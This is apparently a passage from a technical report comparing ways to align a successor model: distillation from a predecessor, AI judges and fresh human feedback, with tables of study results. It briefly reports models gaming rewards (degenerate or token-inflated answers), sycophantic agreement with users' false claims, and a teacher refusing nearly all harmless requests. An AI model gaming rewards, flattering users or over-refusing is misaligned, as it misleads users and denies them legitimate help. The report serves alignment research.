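The student's target is its own probability for each word multiplied by e^(βS), rescaled to sum to one, where S is the word's score and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose the teacher would open the email with "Dear" 70% of the time whether or not it had read the comment, and the student would do so 20% of the time. Direct matching would push the student toward "Dear". Under the remedy, "Dear" scores zero and the student keeps its own greeting. If the comment raises the teacher's probability for "mistake" from 40% to 60%, that word scores 0.33 and the student becomes more likely to use it.

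The student also trains on answers that the teacher writes after seeing the comment, because the student's own answer may depart from the suggested correction after a few words, and the rest of the comment then no longer applies. Moeini and colleagues compared the complete method with SDPO, a standard way of training on a teacher that has seen feedback. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the comments, the students were small Qwen3.5 models, and each student's teacher was a frozen copy of itself.

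| Test | Before training | SDPO | Moeini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 2.8% | 61.0% | 98.3% |
| Robot's behavioral guidelines | 57.3% | 73.7% | 82.1% |
| Chemistry | 31.9% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Physics | 53.8% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Tool use | 47.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |

The gains in biology and materials science were under one percentage point. The main comparison changes both the target and the mix of answers, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from filtering out the teacher's preferences.

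This arrangement would suit training a successor. The predecessor could write the comments while a frozen copy of the successor acted as the teacher, so the two models would not need to use the same tokens. The predecessor's taste in greetings could then reach the successor almost only through the comments. If the predecessor also supplied the probabilities, the filter would matter much more.

This kind of filter cannot remove a fault in the comment itself. The student learned nearly all of the 20 invented facts about where objects were from the judge's comments, though neither student nor teacher knew them at the start. If a predecessor's comments repeated its false belief about reporting mistakes within a day, the successor could learn that belief just as well.

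### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Agrawal and colleagues prove that moving a student toward a better teacher doesn't always improve the student. The methods that match a teacher's probabilities rely on the assumption that it does. In the counterexample, the three possible answers are excellent (worth 1), mediocre (0.5) and bad (0). The teacher is better than the student on average because it gives the excellent answer much more often, but it also gives the bad answer more often and hardly ever gives the mediocre one.

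SDPO uses reverse KL, a measure that penalizes the student most for answers it gives far more often than the teacher does. In this example, the student gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher does. Training sharply lowers the probability of that answer, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives half the time. The table shows one small training step, of size 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

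| Answer | Worth | Student | Teacher | Student after reverse KL | Student after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

In general, a reverse-KL step helps only if the answers the student gives more often than the teacher does tend to be the worse ones. The teacher's average doesn't determine whether this is true. A student that matched the teacher completely would still end up with the teacher's average of 0.325. In practice, training may stop well before then, and the teacher may be changing too.

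Training with forward cross-entropy fixes this problem, which raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how often the teacher gives it. In this example, a small step produces a mixture of nine parts old student and one part teacher, so the average reward rises by a tenth of the gap between the two models' average rewards. The bad answer still becomes slightly more common, because the teacher gives it more often than the old student did, but the gain from the excellent answer outweighs the loss. The proof assumes that the step is small enough, that the student is flexible enough to move in the teacher's direction, and that the two are compared on a fixed set of partial answers.

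Agrawal and colleagues identify a second weakness. Methods such as SDPO correct each word where student and teacher disagree, without tracing the disagreement back to the earlier choice that caused it. If an email goes wrong in its third sentence because of a promise in the first, these methods may not penalize the promise. Their method, DistIL, adds later disagreement to the grades of earlier words. After five hours of training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 76.1% across four sciences with DistIL, compared with 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO. It solved 48.2% of programming problems with DistIL, 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO. The feedback in these experiments consisted of successful attempts, program logs and reference solutions, so they do not test DistIL on written criticism.

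The objection applies to some uses of comments more than others. Kara and Ersoy trained with forward KL, which gives the same word-by-word updates as forward cross-entropy when the teacher is fixed. Song and colleagues weighted each second answer by its score, which makes a bad revision less likely even if the comment encouraged it, provided the score is reliable.

### From puzzles to values

Whether an email is misleading is often a matter of judgment, unlike a wrong turn in a grid, which has a definite location and a correction that anyone can check. A comment on the email is therefore only as good as the critic's judgment. Scoring the second answer separately may not reveal the critic's errors. If the predecessor both wrote the comments and scored the second answers, a bias in its values would shape its advice and then lead it to reward the successor for following that advice.

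The robot test comes closest to measuring conduct. The students controlled a simulated robot that works around people, and they had to follow detailed behavioral guidelines on 240 tasks they had not seen in training. A student passed a task if a judging model found no violation. The critic's comments clearly improved compliance, but the training and test tasks used the same kind of guidelines. The critic and the final judge were also both Gemini models, which might overlook the same faults. The test also does not show whether a student would behave well where the guidelines gave no answer.

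Written critiques added little for the larger models in Constitutional AI, though a more capable critic might do better. More recent research is moving in this direction. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to safety training, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses feedback from users.

Training on comments can also have side effects. When Moeini and colleagues trained a student on tool use, its science scores fell below the untrained model's at every correction strength they tried. Drawing three-quarters of the training answers from the student and a quarter from the teacher kept the drop within 2.1 percentage points in each subject, while larger shares from the teacher increased it. The researchers did not check whether correcting one kind of conduct disturbs another, such as whether comments about honesty make a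 model less likely to refuse.

It is also unclear whether a successor learns the reasons in a comment. A predecessor might write, "Don't blame the software, because the client will rely on this explanation." Song and colleagues' main method trains the successor on the corrected email, which may not mention the reason. A developer could test whether the reasons matter by training one successor on corrections with reasons and another on the same corrections without them, then asking both to help a nurse alter a medication record. None of these experiments makes that comparison.

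## The case for imitating the predecessor

A predecessor may have good habits that nobody has written down. For example, when it helps a user email a client about a spreadsheet error, it might first ask whether the client has already acted on the wrong figures. A judge applying a rubric rewards that question only if the rubric lists it, and a critic suggests it only after noticing that it is missing. A successor trained to imitate the predecessor's replies learns to ask the question because the replies contain it.

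LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) gives a small example of a model learning a habit from its teacher. After on-policy distillation, the model reasoned more briefly, as its teacher did, and kept its performance, although the training included no reward for the task.

Imitation is also simpler to run. Fine-tuning on the predecessor's text needs no reward model or judge, so the successor has no score to inflate with flattering phrases. Thinking Machines similarly calls the reward in on-policy distillation "unhackable" because a successor can only score well by doing what the teacher would probably do, though this slightly overstates the case. Song and Zheng describe an earlier method, MiniLLM, in which students trained without certain safeguards moved closer to the teacher by the chosen measure while learning to write short, repetitive or meaningless answers.

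### Demonstrations against verdicts

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a strong model is more useful for writing answers or for judging them. The study used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to train models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude served as teachers, writing answers for these models to copy. GPT-4 and Claude also served as critics, but in that role they only chose between answers, so this report counts them as judges.

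For the feedback route, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. On the other 90%, the critic chose between an answer by the teacher and one by the fine-tuned model, and they then trained the model on these choices with DPO. For the imitation route, they fine-tuned each base model on a teacher's answers to all the prompts.

They scored the results with AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons won. The same model served as critic and evaluator, with the same instructions in both roles, which should have favored models trained on its judgments.

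After base models were trained to imitate GPT-3.5, further training on feedback from GPT-4 or Claude improved them, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But GPT-3.5 was weaker than either critic. When the base models imitated GPT-4 or Claude instead, every one of them did as well as or better than it had by imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on feedback. When the same strong model supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a stronger model as critic than as teacher.

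Imitation also outperformed online reinforcement learning. In tests on Mistral 7B, Sharma and colleagues found that imitating GPT-4 gained about 20 points over the starting model, DPO with GPT-4's verdicts gained 14.4, and PPO, an online method, gained at most 3.4. They suspect that a limited computing budget reduced PPO's gains.

This is a serious challenge to using the predecessor as a judge, because a model that can judge answers can usually write them too. A developer who uses it only as a judge may be giving up its more valuable use. Sharma and colleagues also question two usual arguments for judging. They cite evidence that language models are often better at producing answers than at telling good ones from bad, and they note that a model must read a prompt and two answers to give one verdict, which can cost more than writing an answer.

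However, their explanation for the result depends on the student being weak. They illustrate it with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitation brings the student close to the teacher, while feedback can only favor the best answers the student already gives, few of which are good. If the student sometimes gave answers above the 80th percentile, feedback could take it past the teacher. This is more likely for a successor with better pretraining than its predecessor. Lee and colleagues found that a small model improved when trained on its own scores, which also suggests that feedback can help without a stronger critic.

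A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers swapped preference data between two models and found that the base model mattered more than which model had written the answers. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% after training on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. A strong successor might therefore gain more from verdicts than most of the models in this study did.

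AlpacaEval also doesn't measure values. The evaluator is instructed to pick the output that "best matches the given instruction". For the spreadsheet request, a convincing email that blames the software matches the instruction better than an honest one, so the test could reward the conduct the developer wants to prevent. A high score shows that GPT-4 or Claude prefers the model's answers to single requests. It is little evidence that the model learned the teacher's honesty or would stay honest under pressure. Sharma and colleagues themselves note that alignment has broader goals than following instructions, and that AI feedback may be a cheap way to pursue them.

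### On-policy distillation: results and costs

Sharma and colleagues tested the simplest form of imitation, which uses answers written in advance. On-policy distillation, in which the predecessor grades each token of the successor's own answers, has since become common in training. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it.

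The most widely quoted figures, which Thinking Machines reproduces, come from Alibaba's work on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Alibaba started with a model that had already been trained to imitate a teacher's text, then compared two ways of continuing its training. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
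|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Song and Zheng point out that these hours don't include the work of creating the stronger teacher. When the teacher is the predecessor model, the developer has already done that work.

Thinking Machines ran a closer comparison of the two signals. It trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps, while the copy reached the same level in fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Thinking Machines attributes the difference to the amount of information in each signal. A score for a whole answer carries the same few bits however long the answer is, whereas grades for each token carry more as the answer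 grows. But reinforcement learning also had to discover the strategy that distillation then passed to the copy.

Another of its experiments resembles a succession more closely. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat. Its accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and accuracy on the documents rose further, to 41%. The older version had restored most of the lost instruction following without erasing what the newer one had learned from the documents. However, the two versions shared an architecture and a size, and following instructions is simpler than honesty.

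On-policy distillation needs access to the predecessor's probabilities, and developers choose how many of them to use. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes three versions. The fullest compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct means more than 150,000 numbers at each position. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that this much data is very demanding to move and store. A smaller version uses only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities, such as the top 16 in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026). The smallest uses only the token the student wrote.

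All three are more complicated when the successor splits text into tokens differently from its predecessor. *Imprinting* (2026) describes a workaround for a Granite student with a Qwen teacher, in which both models score the standard tokenization of the student's text rather than the one the student produced. Otherwise, the student could earn reward just by spelling the same words with more, less likely tokens.

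Whether the successor copies the predecessor's text or has its own text graded also affects which habits survive. Training on the predecessor's text uses forward KL, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher considers likely, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL, which ignores teacher habits that the student never shows. If the successor never asks whether the client has acted on the figures, the predecessor has no chance to reward the question. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tunes on text first, to make new behavior possible, and then distills on-policy.

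This narrower focus can be an advantage in safety training. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL on the grounds that a safe model doesn't need to reproduce every acceptable answer, only to avoid answers that break the policy.

### When a judge's score amounts to imitation

On-policy distillation looks like reinforcement learning from a judge, because the successor generates text, the predecessor scores it, and training raises the score. Whether the predecessor is acting as a judge depends on what the score measures.

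Let p be the successor's probabilities and q the predecessor's, so that each token's grade is log q − log p. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the grades for a whole answer y to a prompt x add up to log q(y | x) − log p(y | x). The average over answers that the successor writes is

E[log q(y | x) − log p(y | x)] = −KL(p ‖ q)

The right-hand side is the negative reverse KL divergence. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when the two models give every answer the same probability, so a successor that maximizes this reward copies the predecessor.

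The opening word of the email shows how rewarding imitation differs from rewarding what a judge approves of. Suppose the predecessor opens with "Sure" 2% of the time and the successor 60% of the time. The successor's average reward for the opening word is −1.68. This rises to zero if the successor cuts "Sure" to 2%, but falls to −0.02 if it then drops the word altogether. A judge who disliked "Sure" would prefer that the successor never use it, but a likelihood reward penalizes the successor for improving on its predecessor.

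The same link appears in the standard objective for reinforcement learning, which subtracts β · KL(p ‖ p₀) from the expected reward, where p is the policy being trained and p₀ is a reference model. Suppose the reward is β · log(q / p₀), which is high when the predecessor q assigns an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The p₀ terms cancel, leaving −β · KL(p ‖ q), so the best policy is again the predecessor.

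Under this objective, every reward defines a target model that the successor is trained toward. The target is the predecessor if the reward is the likelihood the predecessor assigns to a response, and the successor's own starting point, adjusted by the rule, if the reward is a verdict under a written rule.

Suppose the predecessor is honest in 95% of its emails but pads 80% of them with apologies, while the successor starts out honest in 40% and pads 25%. A judge that applies only an honesty rule scores honest emails three points higher, with β at 1. Training on that score leads to a different successor than training on a reward for imitating the predecessor.

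| Email | Successor at the start | Best policy under likelihood reward | Best policy under honesty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, brief | 30% | 19% | 70% |
| Honest, padded | 10% | 76% | 23% |
| Dishonest, brief | 45% | 1% | 5% |
| Dishonest, padded | 15% | 4% | 2% |

Both rewards make the successor honest more than 90% of the time. The likelihood reward also raises the share of padded emails to 80%, while the honesty rule leaves it at 25%. A judge that scored apologies as honesty would narrow that difference.

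Some judges also output probabilities, such as 80% for "answer 1 is better". This is still judging rather than imitation, because the probability applies to the verdict, not the answer's text.

A predecessor can also read a constitution before it assigns probabilities to the successor's text. This resembles judging under a written rule, except that the successor learns from those probabilities, which reflect everything about how the predecessor writes. *EOPSA* (2026), which gives a teacher guidelines on refusing harmful requests, reports that the guidelines cause large shifts in style, which dilute the safety signal with irrelevant words. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* finds that this kind of safety training can make the model's range of answers collapse, and traces the problem to the teacher that has read the constitution. Its remedy is to recalibrate the teacher before distillation.

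### A borderline case: Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) combine a constitution with preference pairs, so their method looks like the judge route. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones and one devoted to human flourishing. Each character's constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

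A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treated GLM's answer to each prompt as preferred and the small model's as rejected.

The researchers always treated GLM's answer as the better one because GLM had written it, and no judge compared the answers. The pairs therefore taught the student everything that set GLM's answers apart from its own, including any difference in length or phrasing. The researchers also added a small imitation loss on GLM's answers. This makes the method closer to imitation than to judging, though the student also learns to move away from its old answers. The constitution guided the writing of GLM's answers, whereas in Constitutional AI it guided a choice between two answers by the same model.

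In a second stage, each student generated 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on this text. This extended the character beyond what GLM's answers had shown.

Maiya and colleagues tested how deeply training had instilled the character. The original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then continued the conversation after the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier predicted the intended character from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

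| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The three students also became more alike. The researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose to display them, and the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less inclined to show traits opposed to their constitutions, although the constitutions describe only desired traits. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its wording. This is some of the best evidence that training a model to imitate another's text can pass on behavior that no rule spells out, even between model families.

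One reason for caution is that GLM both wrote the answers the students copied and judged which traits the students displayed, so the trait measurements may favor GLM's idea of each character. The researchers acknowledge this risk of circularity. They also conclude that training barely affected general ability except in the malicious character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one. Another reason for caution is that all the students were much smaller than a typical successor.

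### Three limits and the replies to them

**The predecessor may hold the successor back.** A successor that matches its predecessor perfectly has gained nothing from being newer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only when the two models think in compatible ways and the teacher offers something the student has not already learned. An older model may have nothing new to offer in mathematics, but its conduct could still be new to a successor that has just finished pretraining.

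One reply is to imitate the predecessor only on prompts where its conduct matters. In the company-document experiment, the teacher could answer only 18% of the questions about the documents, but distilling from it on chat prompts did not reduce the student's knowledge.

A more precise reply is to copy the change that alignment training made in the predecessor instead of the predecessor itself. Song and Zheng describe a method called Direct-OPD, which compares a teacher's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and applies the difference to the student's starting model. With alignment training in place of reinforcement learning on a task, the successor's target would be

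target ∝ p₀ · (q₁ / q₀)

where p₀ is the successor's starting probability for an answer, and q₀ and q₁ are the predecessor's probabilities before and after alignment. Suppose alignment raised the predecessor's share of honest emails from 20% to 95%. A successor that starts at 40% would then aim for 98%. If the predecessor wrote clumsy code equally often before and after alignment, the ratio for clumsy code would be 1 and the successor's coding would stay as it was. But if alignment training had also taught the predecessor to over-apologize, that habit would carry over too.

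A related method, G-OPD, exaggerates the teacher's difference from a reference model to push the student beyond the teacher. Song and Zheng report that this can help in mathematics and programming, but that too much exaggeration comes with worse performance and longer answers.

**Copied text may not fit the successor's own mistakes.** *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) shows this for safety. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, which had safety built into its pretraining, and the student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks and kept it about as useful as before. Training on the teacher's text instead could leave it less robust than ordinary safety training did. This is a rare test of whether behavior transfers between models with different pretraining, although both models are very small.

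On-policy distillation only partly answers the objection, because the successor's mistakes can also confuse the predecessor. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher becomes less able to reach the right answer as the student's preceding text gets longer. *EOPSA* describes the same problem in safety training, where the teacher's guidance breaks down late in an answer that began badly. Some newer methods first train the teacher to recover from the student's typical errors. For a predecessor, this would mean altering the model whose good conduct the developer had already checked.

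**The successor also learns the predecessor's errors.** An extreme case is the malicious character in Open Character Training, whose constitution called for advice that sounds helpful but misleads. GLM's answers therefore included subtle errors. After training on those answers, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%.

How much a successor inherits from its predecessor depends on the kind of imitation. In the synthetic tests that Song and Zheng describe, on-policy distillation with reverse KL passed on ways of working through a problem more readily than facts the student had never learned. A successor trained this way might pick up its predecessor's careful manner without the false belief about reporting mistakes within a day. Forward KL passed on facts better, presumably including false ones.

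Developers can also restrict what the successor copies. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly toward safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student was trained only on the teacher's probabilities for safety-related words, and it did not pick up the habit of refusing harmless requests. However, somebody has to decide which words matter. Training only on safety-related words would probably also leave out the predecessor's unwritten habit of asking whether the client had acted on the wrong figures, which was a reason to choose imitation.

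## The case for fresh human feedback

People set the standard a predecessor is supposed to apply. They wrote its constitution, compared its answers and decided it behaved well enough to use. If that model judges its successor, and the successor judges the model after it, nobody has to compare the newest model with what people originally wanted. A mistake in the first model's judgment can then pass down several generations. Supporters of fresh human feedback conclude that people should check every generation directly.

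A fixed judge can also lose agreement with the intended human standard because the cases it assesses have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift. A predecessor whose verdicts matched people's on short emails might match them less often when its successor spends a week on a software project, and only new human verdicts would reveal the difference.

### How often people agree

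People themselves don't always agree on the standard, and how often they agree depends on the task. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked professional work against objective criteria, such as whether a calculated figure was correct. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people whether a model's response broke a given rule. *TaP* (2025) collected preferences between two answers to the same prompt, while professionals in *GDPval* (2025) compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers compared research proposals. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated how strongly answers endorsed limitations on human rights, on a scale from 1 to 5.

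| Task | Two people agree | Model and person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Objective checks (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Rule violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Preferences between answers (*TaP*) | Nearly 80% | About 80%, at most 90% |
| Research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 77% | 60% (best model) |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66% |
| Human rights ratings, exact match | 56% | 80% and 62% |

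The rows are not directly comparable, because two people guessing at random would agree on about half of two-way choices but less often on a five-point scale. On most of these tasks, the model agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. The clear exception is comparing research proposals, where nearly all the models were hard to distinguish from chance. That task had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

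People also agreed most often on those 92 pairs. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked through their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments held with strong confidence. Requiring a clear gap in scores raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal, so developers can remove some of the noise in human labels by letting annotators talk to each other.

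On human rights, the model matched each student more often than the students matched each other, which can happen when a judge takes a middle position. Combining ratings also raises agreement. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people's ratings of a text's stance correlated with one another at 0.77 on average, and three models' ratings at 0.79. The median human rating and the median model rating correlated more strongly, at 0.85, because a median removes some of each rater's noise. A fair test therefore has to compare the judge and the human rater against the same target.

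### When models agree with one another

A developer without fresh human labels might ask several models to judge the same answers and trust the verdicts they share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared verdicts are trustworthy. They used 42 judges, including 15 existing models and 27 variants they had fine-tuned or given examples to follow.

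The study's main comparison covers 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu. Three people and five of the models rated every answer. The rubric for task quality covered requirements that a rater could verify. The study treats its other two rubrics, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content), as subjective. A second set of answers gave medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

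The researchers treated each judge's scores as a direction in space and measured its angle from the human scores:

θ = arccos |r|

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The angle is 0° for a perfect correlation and 90° for no correlation. To make the comparison fair, the researchers held out one human rater and compared both that person and each model with the average of the other two. If they had compared models with the average of all three people, but people only with each other, the models would have looked better than people on task quality.

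| Rubric | Correlation between models | Correlation between people | Correlation between model and person | Model's angle | Held-out person's angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 60.7° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 73.1° | 63.8° |

On the two subjective rubrics, models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but models agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much. Random error cannot explain the gap. If models and people were all measuring the same quality with independent errors, the model-person correlation would be the geometric mean of the model-model and person-person correlations. For linguistic acceptability that would be about 0.36, but the actual correlation was 0.207. The models therefore share some preference or blind spot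 that people do not have. On task quality, where answers can be checked, models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other.

Adding judges helps only up to a point. On task quality, the average of two models came closer to the human reference than a held-out person did. On linguistic acceptability, the average of all five models was still 67.6° away. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be 66.5° away, slightly farther than the held-out person's 64.4°. The claim that no panel could match a person on hallucinations rests on a small estimated gap of under one degree. Choosing judges from different companies would not guarantee independence. In the medical set, the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores each combined models from different companies.

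Fine-tuning on human labels widened the range of scores the models used but didn't bring those scores closer to people's. In the medical set, three open models initially used about a third of the range that people used. After fine-tuning they used the full range, but their angle from the human scores stayed at 87–88°. Showing one fine-tuned model human-rated examples while it scored worked better, raising its correlation with people to 0.184. Part of the large gap may reflect disagreement among the 15 annotators, which can't be measured because the set merges their ratings.

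A developer can get some warning from the human ratings alone. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated how many independent ways the three raters' scores varied:

d = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The λ values measure how much of the variation in the ratings lies along each independent pattern. The result is 1 if all three raters' scores rise and fall together and 3 if their scores are unrelated and equally varied. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the subjective rubrics, so it separated the two kinds of rubric before any model had judged an answer, but it did not predict which subjective cases would have the largest gaps.

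The study has only one rubric with checkable answers. The size of the effect also varied by language, with correlations between models exceeding those between models and people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. None of the rubrics covers honesty or harm, and none of the judges was used to train a successor. Still, the conduct a predecessor is supposed to pass on is mostly a matter of judgment, where the study found agreement between models least trustworthy.

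### The faults of human labels

Critics of human feedback reply that people are a poor standard too. Human feedback is also expensive, especially when the work is complex. In *GDPval*, each human comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

Human raters are also inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with the same probability each time, that probability must be 80% to produce 68% agreement. Even a judge that always picked the answer each person truly preferred would then match only 80% of their choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators in two widely used datasets also scored similar cases inconsistently.

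Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that they may read an ambiguous answer differently or hold different values, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A predecessor that applies one constitution gives more consistent verdicts, but it favors one view without showing that the others are wrong.

Some work is also too difficult for people to check unaided. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), an AI assistant outperformed people without specialist knowledge on most items in a safety benchmark, although people did clearly better on a small set. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They made the final decision, but their labels still depended partly on a model.

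The criticism of human feedback most relevant to a model's behavior is that people reward flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

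Newer evidence suggests that the human preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three preference datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which contains crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people across five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed.

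However, some cases were more troubling than the average. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The choice of labelers and the instructions they receive can therefore change what a model learns about flattery.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. If a reward model learned only this pattern, it would score agreeable answers about 0.35 points higher, the natural logarithm of 35.5/24.9. Training with the usual reinforcement learning objective and β = 0.1 would then raise a model's share of agreeable answers from 50% to 97%. Real reward models learn many other patterns that would limit this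 effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how preference training can magnify such a bias.

But sycophancy also has sources other than human preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from before and after various stages of training. Every pretrained model already shifted its answer toward a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer after the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every later version, including those that had gone through supervised fine-tuning without any preference training.

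Replacing people with a model doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write judging rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. They picked these values because judges applying them tended to favor sycophantic answers. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then used GRPO to train one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge's scores under that rubric, and another copy under a rubric that favored the opposite value.

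After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. Values picked at random had mixed effects. An aligned predecessor with a badly worded constitution could therefore teach flattery too, although this effect was small.

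### What happens over many generations

A simple model shows why supporters of human feedback worry about repeated succession. Let b be the share of test conversations in which a model shows some flaw, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. In the next generation,

b(next) = ρ(1 − h)b + ε

where ρ is the share of the flaw that the successor inherits, h is the share that a human audit removes, and ε is the amount that each generation adds. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. They start from a first model with no flaw and add one percentage point per generation, so ε is 0.01.

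| Inherited (ρ) | Removed by audit (h) | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | Grows without limit |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 6.1% | 15.9% | Grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.9% | 6.0% | 8.3% |

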